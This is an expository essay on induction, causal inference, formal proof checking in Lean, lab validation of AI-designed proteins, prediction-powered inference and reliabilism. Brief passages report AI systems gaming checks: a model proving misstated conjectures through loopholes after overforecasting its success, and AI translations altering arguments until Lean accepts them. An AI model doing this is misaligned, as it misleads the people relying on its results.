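Even if we assume the future will resemble the past, we still have to decide in which respects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect the same of the next one.

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue". In one version, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2031, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the green pattern, we predict that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green, but if we extend the grue pattern, we predict that they will be blue.

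Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. "Green" would need a date in a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green afterwards), so the date in the definition of "grue" is a poor reason to reject it. A better reason to prefer "green" is that an emerald's colour depends on impurities such as chromium, which the date doesn't affect. That reason is itself a conclusion from experience, so it rests on further assumptions. Some philosophers think that each inference depends on its own factual assumption in this way, which would replace Hume's circle with a long chain of assumptions.

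Machine learning has more ordinary versions of the grue problem. In the early Covid-19 data, recognising the source of a scan worked as well as recognising the disease. Scans from another hospital could tell those two rules apart, whereas no emerald examined before t can tell green from grue.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) presents the theorems he first published in the 1990s as a formal version of these worries. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the main result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner tastes six kinds and predicts whether the other two are tasty.

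Suppose the first six all taste bad. One learner predicts that the last two will also be bad, and a contrary learner predicts that both will be good. The table gives the share of each learner's predictions that are wrong in each possible case.

| Truth about the last two bowls | Predicts bad, bad | Predicts good, good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good, bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
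| Good, good | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any other learner would have the same average, because each prediction is right in half of the possible cases and wrong in the other half. A target function is one complete way of labelling all the possible inputs. If there are two labels and every target function is equally likely, then for every learning algorithm

expected error on inputs outside the training data = 1/2

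Wolpert concludes that, averaged over all target functions, an engineer who picks the model with the worst held-out score does as well on unseen inputs as one who picks the model with the best.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that all target functions are equally likely. This is the same as labelling every input with a separate coin flip, so tasting six bowls gives no information about the seventh. In the urn formula, it corresponds to an infinite k. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible.

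Real labels do not look like coin flips. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. The shortest program for a random string of labels is rarely much shorter than the string itself, and the chance that it is at least 100 bits shorter is at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

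A good classifier can be used to describe real labels in few bits. If it always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, a yes-or-no label takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits instead of 1, and 10,000 labels take about 1,520 bits. The total must also include a description of the classifier, or a network that had memorised every label would seem to compress them to nothing. Even with the classifier included, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels well below the length that random labels would need, for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard sets of photographs.

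In experiments, neural networks also favoured simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was much more likely to generate simple number sequences than complex ones, and language models with random, untrained weights had a similar preference. Networks designed for photographs generalised well on unrelated problems, such as predicting airline delays. A general preference for simplicity seems to suit many real problems.

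Wolpert never recommended assuming that all functions are equally likely. He replies to such findings that disproving this assumption does not, by itself, favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well only if its inductive bias matches the problems it is used on. A learner biased towards simple patterns would do worse than chance in a world where those patterns regularly broke, and our evidence that we don't live in such a world comes from past data, so Hume's question remains.

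Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a more modest defence of learning algorithms. Many standard methods take data and a set of candidate rules as inputs. Theory can guarantee that such a method will probably find a rule close to the best in the set, given enough data from the same population as the future cases. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the set contains a good rule, which depends on the problem. The no-free-lunch theorem still allows a learner to succeed in our world, because it only rules out one that succeeds in every possible world.

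### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Even if the future were exactly like the past and we had enough data to know every probability precisely, some questions about causes would still be open. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with medical examples like these.

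| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y given x) | What does this symptom indicate about the disease? |
| Intervening | P(y given do(x)) | Will my headache go away if I take aspirin? |
| Imagining otherwise | P(y_x given x′, y′) | My headache went away after I took aspirin. Would it have gone away without it? |

The term do(x) means somebody sets X to x from outside, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. The term y_x is the outcome that would have followed if X had been x, when in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′.

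To see how the first two levels differ, let X be 1 if a person exercises and Y be 1 if they are healthy. Each is 1 for half the population, and the two agree in 80 per cent of people. At least three invented worlds would produce these figures:

- Exercise causes health. A coin flip decides whether a person exercises, and Y has an 80 per cent chance of matching X.
- Health causes exercise. A coin flip decides whether a person is healthy, and X has an 80 per cent chance of matching Y.
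- An inherited trait causes both. A coin flip decides who has the trait. X always matches it, and Y has an 80 per cent chance of matching it.

| World | Both 1 | Only X is 1 | Only Y is 1 | Both 0 | Chance that Y = 1 if we set X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes health | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Health causes exercise | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| A trait causes both | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

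In all three worlds, 80 per cent of the people who exercise are healthy. If a government made everyone exercise, the healthy share would rise to 80 per cent in the world where exercise causes health but stay at 50 per cent in the other two. A billion more records would give the same four percentages, and a network trained to predict health from exercise would learn the same rule in every world.

An experiment can reveal the difference. Researchers could choose 50 people at random and make them exercise. They could then expect about 40 to be healthy if exercise causes health, and about 25 if it does not. To find out whether health causes exercise, they would have to change people's health instead.

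Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such ambiguity is normal. They represent a world by a structural causal model, which consists of variables, a function that computes each variable from its causes and unobserved background factors, and the probabilities of those factors. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered for almost all such models. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. When the two levels are seeing and intervening, the result holds for every model.

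Experiments have a similar limit. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which half of all patients survive, with or without a certain treatment. In one world, the treatment does nothing. In the other, it saves the half who would otherwise have died and kills the rest. A randomised trial gives the same result in both worlds, so it can't show whether a patient who died after receiving the treatment was killed by it or would have died anyway. Researchers might find out by identifying the background factor that divides the patients.

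The theorem does not rule out learning about causes by observation, as Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise. It covers inferences from data alone, and people usually know more than the data. If we know that the exercise came before the good health, and that nothing else influenced both, then exercise must have caused the good health, and its effect is the observed 80 per cent.

Under weaker assumptions, data can sometimes reveal part of the causal structure. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a random timer are unrelated, but each is related to wet grass. If there are no hidden causes and no effects exactly cancel out, the wet grass must be an effect of the other two. But a third variable does not always show which way causation runs. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y, with a 90 per cent match at each step. The data would look the same if the chain ran from Y to X, but setting X to 1 would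 make the probability that Y = 1 82 per cent if the chain runs from X to Y, and 50 per cent if it runs from Y to X.

### Experiments in text

Language models train on text, which contains much more than records of who exercised and who was healthy. A journal article may report that researchers assigned exercise at random and measured its effect. A model trained on that article receives the result of an intervention without intervening itself. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not prevent the model from learning that result, provided the article is right.

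Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal facts, but argue that language models are not themselves causal. They conjecture that a model that answers a causal question correctly has learned correlations between statements of causal facts and is reciting those facts. Their evidence suggests that the models of the time did even this poorly.

This objection concerns how a model reaches an answer, not whether the answer is true. Someone who learned about the exercise trial from a newspaper also repeats a causal fact that other people discovered. Recitation becomes a problem when the text doesn't contain the answer and the model has to work it out, so the most informative tests use causes that the model cannot have read about.

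DiscoverPhysics, which uses invented laws of motion, is a test of this kind, and placing particles in its simulated worlds is an intervention. When Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded there, it was not reciting the laws, although it may well have drawn on descriptions of how physicists run experiments.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) provides evidence that a system can learn how to experiment from data it had no part in producing, especially if the data include explanations. The system can use what it learned once it is able to act. The paper does not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning, and the researchers expect further training in active settings to produce more robust strategies.

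An agent that can run experiments can test the effects of the variables it can change, instead of inferring them from observation alone. If it has access to a computer, for example, it can change one line of a program and run it again. But it cannot make half of a population smoke for thirty years, so to estimate the effects of long-term smoking it depends on records and assumptions, as people do.

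### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Some tasks are impossible without causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To judge their risks without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this claim: an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their theorem has several conditions:

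- The shifts include every "local intervention" on the environment's variables, even those the agent can't observe, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at 1 or reversing it.
- After each shift, the agent's regret stays below some limit δ. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's own.
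- The agent's decisions do not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. Classifying images meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- Some shifts change which decision is best.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which a variable matters but never changes the expected score.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the result stronger, because the agent would also need any knowledge it needs here if it didn't have this help.

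The proof works by reading the causal model off the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a person is healthy and earns one point if it is right. A tester makes the person ill with probability r and otherwise makes them exercise. If exercise causes health, the chance that the person is healthy is 0.8 × (1 − r), so the best bet changes from "healthy" to "ill" when r passes 0.375. In the other two worlds the chance is 0.5 × (1 − r), and "ill" is the best bet as soon as r is above 0. From the value of r at which an ideal agent changes its bet, the tester can calculate

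P(healthy given do(exercise)) = 0.5 / (1 − r)

An agent with small regret may change its bet slightly too early or too late. If exercise causes health and the limit on regret is 0.04 points, the agent could switch anywhere between r = 0.35 and r = 0.40, which gives estimates from 0.77 to 0.83 instead of 0.8. Richens and Everitt prove that when the limit on regret, δ, is small, the largest possible error grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model.

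An agent with only the four percentages from the health records could not meet the theorem's conditions. At r = 0.2, the best bet is "healthy" if exercise causes health and "ill" if it does not. Whichever bet it makes, the agent will lose at least 0.2 points on average in one of those two worlds. Similarly, Richens and Everitt show that a classifier that adapts to both covariate shift and label shift must have learned whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. Labelled examples from one population generally aren't enough to learn this.

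The theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for making decisions, carries the same information as an approximate causal model. It does not show that the agent contains a separate component that represents causes, or that any existing system has learned a causal model. An AI weather model that forecasts some record temperatures well has adapted to a few shifts, not to every local intervention.

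Richens and Everitt expect that the result also holds for agents whose decisions affect their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that decisions affect the score by changing the environment.

### Is the problem the data or the model?

When a model gets something wrong, we can ask whether two worlds with different right answers would have produced the same training data. If so, even a better learner would need different data or better assumptions to fix the error. If another learner succeeds with the same data and no extra assumptions, the problem is in the model.

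By this test, many of the failures in DiscoverPhysics came from limits of the models, because the benchmark would have let them run better experiments. The failure of weather networks trained without strong storms is harder to classify. Physics programs can forecast such storms, but they use laws that scientists established from other evidence, so their success does not show that the data on weaker storms contained enough information to forecast strong ones.

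What a language model can learn from patterns in text depends on what people have found out and written down. Suppose a model is wrong about a drug's effect even though its training text included several clear reports of a trial. The model has failed to encode, recall or apply the result, and better training could correct that. If nobody has run a trial, and the patient records fit several causal explanations, a larger model trained on the same text has no better basis for an answer. A confident reply might happen to be right, but a doctor would not be justified in believing it without further evidence, such as a trial or a good reason to reject the other explanations.

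## How can a result be checked without trusting the model?

A doctor often can't quickly check a model's confident answer, but some answers are easy to check. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can check by multiplying them, whether the model calculated, memorised or guessed them. Many mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, as are some designs that a laboratory can build and test. These checks don't depend on the model's reliability, but each one settles only the exact question it tests.

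### How Lean checks a proof

A written proof leaves out steps that its author thinks are obvious, and a referee can miss a mistake in one of them. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

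Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "integer" in ordinary programming. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof then means checking that an object has the type it should have:

1. A person or an AI writes the statement, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
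2. A person or an AI writes a proof, often with short commands such as "simplify".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof object.
4. A program called the kernel compares every step of that object with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because Lean's kernel should reject a bad one. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" or add an unproved axiom, but Lean will list every axiom a theorem depends on.

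The kernel can contain mistakes too. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences. Lean accepted it in July 2026 because of a kernel bug, which its developers have since fixed. The best protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces four more, two of which come with formal proofs that their checking method is sound. Those proofs assume that set theory is consistent, and they don't rule out bugs in the software that compiles and runs the checkers.

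### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. It implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions.

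The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. A computer could check the code, even though no referee could have read the drafts.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The statement answers four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about AI-generated proofs that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a week earlier.

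| Question | Evidence for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

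The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could interfere with them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A day later, Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted it.

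Rubinstein used Claude to run his checks of the original proof, and Claude wrote one of the two formally verified kernels under human supervision. The result doesn't depend on either contribution, because other people ran their own checks with kernels Claude didn't write, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat those checks.

### What a certificate leaves open

Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement as written, which may differ from what people think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

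A more common problem is that the code proves less than the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

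The 100-conjecture study, in which a model proved far fewer conjectures than it had forecast, also produced two valid proofs of the wrong statement. One problem concerned an equation for a curved surface f, built from the quantity

w = (det D²f)^a

where det D²f describes how the surface curves and a is a fixed number. According to the conjecture, if a lies outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3, every solution that meets certain conditions is quadratic. The model chose a = 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so w is constant. The equation constrains only the second derivatives of w, which are then all 0, so every surface of the right general kind is a solution. The model offered

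f = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴

which is not quadratic. This refutes the statement as written but tells us nothing about the values of a that the problem's authors had in mind.

The other problem concerned varifolds, generalised surfaces that can consist of many weighted layers. Roughly, the claim was that a varifold that fits a smooth surface extremely closely at a point must lie inside that surface near the point. The model took a flat plane and added infinitely many parallel planes, ever closer to it, with weights that shrink so fast that they barely affect the fit. The added planes lie outside the original one, so the claim fails. But the added planes have fractional weights, and the original conjecture allows only whole-number weights, a condition the researchers had left out of their version.

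A certificate may also depend on facts that nobody has proved in Lean. Mathlib lacks many tools of modern geometry, so Khaitan and colleagues wrote the missing facts into their theorems as hypotheses. Each such theorem has the form "if H, then C". If H is false, the theorem is still valid, but it gives no reason to believe C. For example, the proof of one pair of linked conjectures assumes a lemma that certain sequences of functions have convergent subsequences.

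The study's abstract mentions assumed facts for "a couple of questions", but its appendix lists them for eight of the nine conjectures that count as solved. The ninth proof uses standard formulas as definitions. Most of the assumed facts are standard results, and an expert can check them much faster than a whole proof. The two proofs that exploited missing conditions relied on no assumed facts, so a formal proof can be complete even if the problem was misstated.

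Khaitan and colleagues compared the formal statements with the informal ones by having one language model translate the Lean code back into English and another look for discrepancies. This check found two errors in an early draft. It again requires some trust in models, but only for the statement, not the proof. All 13 final files passed, including the two with missing conditions, presumably because the comparison used the problems as the researchers had written them.

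This comparison takes more work for some theorems than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib had a vetted statement before the proof existed. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean-verified results, partly to help readers who can't check such things themselves.

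A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, and found that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes Lean's check. The Lean version still proves the theorem if the formal statement is right, but the written argument may contain a mistake.

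### Proved but not yet understood

A certificate shows that a theorem is true without explaining why. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

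Their argument is partly about construct validity. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of new understanding, because a person could hardly do it without developing new ideas and had to explain the solution to others. A proof that exists only as 17 million lines of code may contain new ideas, but nobody learns them from the code.

Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems but only reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. The checks could therefore justify people in believing the hypothesis well before anyone could explain the whole proof in ordinary mathematical terms.

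A theorem is useful even before anyone understands its proof. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers and proved that it never fails if a generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. Mathematicians can now rely on the test without that condition, even if they haven't read the new proof. But they will have to understand the proof's methods to adapt them to other problems.

### Testing designs in a laboratory

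Someone has to make a newly designed protein and measure whether it binds to its target, because no proof can establish that it will. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 tested designs (10.9 per cent) bound, including at least one for every target.

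A positive test can make it likely that a design binds, even when most designs do not. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 designs, of which 110 bind, and the test detects 95 per cent of binders and gives a false positive for 2 per cent of the rest. (Both error rates are invented.) It will flag about 104 binders and 18 others, so a flagged design has about an 85 per cent chance of being a binder. If the laboratory repeats the test on the flagged designs, and the errors are independent, about 99 binders and, on average, fewer than one non-binder will pass again. A design that passes twice therefore has a more than 99 per cent chance of being a binder.

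The model is a reliable source of binders only when combined with the repeated test. Its success rate mainly affects how many designs a laboratory must test. If the designs succeed independently, a laboratory must test 26 at a success rate of 10.9 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a rate of 19 per cent, at which the laboratory must test 15. The two rates are not a fair comparison of the models, because they come from different experiments and the 10.9 per cent also depends on the specialised models that filtered GPT-6.2's designs.

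A test is more convincing if the people who run it don't know which result to expect. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which two Claude models ran protein design campaigns with specialised software. Two outside laboratories received the sequences in shuffled order, without the model's name or its ranking of the designs. They measured binding by placing the proteins on a sensor and exposing them to the target at several concentrations. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound. Among those that Claude had ranked first, 49 per cent bound, so its ranking helped predict which designs would bind.

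The laboratories also tested proteins already known to bind the targets, as positive controls. For one target, a protein called MBP, the known binder bound but none of the designs did, so the test was working and the designs had failed. Another target clumped together during the tests and gave no usable results, so the study left out all 120 designs for it instead of counting them as failures.

A positive result leaves many questions unanswered. The two laboratories used different criteria for what counts as a binder, so the hit rate depends partly on those criteria. Nobody determined the structure of any design bound to its target, so where each protein attaches is still a prediction. Finding out whether any of the designs would work as a drug would take many more experiments.

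### Checking a sample instead of every case

Some questions involve too many cases for anyone to check them all. Suppose an ecologist wants to know what share of a huge photograph archive shows a gull. A model labels 10,000 photographs drawn at random and marks 30 per cent as showing one. A person labels another 500 random photographs by hand and finds gulls in 25 per cent. The model marks 31 per cent of the same 500, so it evidently marks too many.

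Prediction-powered inference uses the hand-labelled sample to correct the model's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). If f is the model's label for a photograph and Y the true one, each counted as 0 or 1, the estimate is

θ = (average f on the N unlabelled cases) + (average of Y − f on the n hand-labelled cases)

which here gives 0.30 + (0.25 − 0.31) = 0.24, or 24 per cent. The result is slightly below the 25 per cent in the hand-labelled sample because the model marked more positives there than in the larger sample (31 against 30 per cent), a sign that the 500 photographs happened to contain a few too many gulls.

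An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √( Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n )

The second variance depends on how often the model is wrong about individual photographs. Suppose that, among the 500, it marks 35 photographs without gulls as positive and misses 5 with gulls. Then Y − f is −1 for 35 photographs, 1 for 5 and 0 for the rest, so its average is −0.06 and its variance is 40/500 − 0.06² = 0.0764. The variance of f is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is therefore

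1.96 × √(0.21/10,000 + 0.0764/500) = 0.026

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 29.1–30.9% |
| 500 hand labels alone | 25% | 21.2–28.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24% | 21.4–26.6% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't reflect the model's mistakes. With hand labels alone, the ecologist would need about 1,080 of them, instead of 500, to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

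The method works regardless of the model's design or accuracy, but it requires the hand-labelled cases to be a random sample from the same population as the others. If the ecologist labelled only photographs from sunny days, on which the model marked 26 per cent and the true figure was 25, the correction would be −1 point instead of −6, and the estimate would be 29 per cent. The interval would not account for this error. The hand labels must also be correct, and the model must not have been trained on them, because its errors on those photographs would then be unusually small.

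A poor model can make the interval wider than hand labels alone would. If the model had 65 false alarms and 35 misses among the 500, the estimate would still be 24 per cent, but the margin would be 4.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the hand labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic's *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the model an adjustable weight λ:

θ = (average Y on the hand-labelled cases) + λ × (average f on the unlabelled cases − average f on the hand-labelled cases)

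With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the model. For the poor model, the best λ is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 24.5 per cent with a margin of 3.3 points.

The ecologist has to estimate λ from the same hand labels, which adds some error. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Mani, Xu and colleagues worked out when the method still reduces the overall error. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the model's outputs and the truth must be greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of hand labels. That threshold is 0.04 for 500 labels and 0.24 for 20, so a weak model can make the estimate worse when there are few labels.

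In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2025), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues used a language model's stated confidence to choose texts for people to label, selecting more of those the model was likely to get wrong. Texts then have unequal chances of being selected, but the researchers know those chances and can weight the results to compensate. If the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, the estimate is less precise but not biased.

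Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, studied how to make many related estimates at once, such as the share of photographs that show gulls in each of 200 nature reserves. With only a few hand labels per reserve, each corrected estimate is noisy. Their method moves each one towards the model's prediction by an amount that depends on how well such predictions have matched the hand labels across all the reserves. This lowers the average error but can make the estimate worse for a reserve where the model is unusually inaccurate.

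## When no independent check exists, is a good track record enough?

A passenger in a driverless car can't check the software's next decision before the car acts on it. A doctor who uses a model to estimate a patient's risk of a stroke within ten years can't wait ten years to see what happens. In such cases, people rely on the system's track record. Some philosophers hold that reliability is enough to justify belief in an output, even if nobody can explain how the system produced it.

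### Beliefs from a reliable process

The best-known theory of this kind is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He argued that beliefs based on wishful thinking or guesswork are unjustified because these processes often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, so they justify the beliefs they produce.

On this theory, justification comes in degrees. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing it is there than one who glimpses it from far away, because close looks lead to fewer mistakes. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

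Even perfect reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. Belief in a conclusion is then justified only if belief in the premises is too. Similarly, even if a language model summarises documents faithfully, its summary of an untrustworthy document doesn't justify anyone in believing what the document says.

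Critics object that a reliable source is not enough to justify a belief if the believer has no reason to think the source is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York. The belief seems unjustified, even though it comes from a reliable process. Someone who believes a new model without knowing anything about its past performance is in much the same position as Norman, even if the model is excellent.

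Evidence of reliability can't come from the system alone. In another story from the encyclopedia, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such apparent successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but no reading could have counted against it. A track record is evidence only if somebody checked the past cases independently, for example by measuring the fuel or waiting for the outcome. Even then, it is hard to decide how far success in those cases supports belief in a case that nobody can check.

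### Reliability without transparency

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything relevant to judging its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. An ordinary sorting program is opaque to most people who use it, but they could learn how it works. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because no person or group could follow such fast and complex calculations. Large neural networks raise the same problem.

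Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies Goldman's idea to such systems. According to his computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a system that produces true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. People can judge this without following the calculations, by looking for three types of reliability indicator:

- Technical performance: the developers built the system soundly, handled the data properly and validated its outputs.
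- Scientific practice: the system draws on established theories and concepts, and people with the relevant expertise helped to build it.
- Social scrutiny: other researchers try to replicate the results, debate them and compare them with what they already know.

Durán illustrates the need for all three with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to label identity photographs "criminal" or "non-criminal". It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. The original network had therefore probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference could have been in how people took or selected them. Durán objects that the network, despite its impressive technical performance, had no connection with any established theory or evidence about crime, and so lacked the other indicators.

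A better example is BenevolentAI, a system that used established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs to help researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. The researchers largely agreed, which narrowed the range of patients for whom the recommendation was justified. But the researchers also tested the drug in the laboratory, so the case doesn't show that the indicators would have been enough on their own.

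Durán accepts that no indicator guarantees reliability and that he has no general rule for weighing indicators that conflict. The indicators are best treated as evidence of reliability, since a community of experts can approve a system that later proves unreliable.

### Reliable at what?

To measure how reliable a process is, we first have to decide which cases belong to it. Suppose Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process behind his belief that it is a maple could be vision, vision in good light, or recognising maples through a window, and each may have a different success rate. Goldman noticed this difficulty himself, and Conee and Feldman developed it into a major objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. If we describe the process so narrowly that it happens only once, it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable,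 depending on whether that one belief is true.

Waymo's driverless cars show why the choice matters. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance driven without a human driver as 271 million miles. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, the cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

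An independent study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

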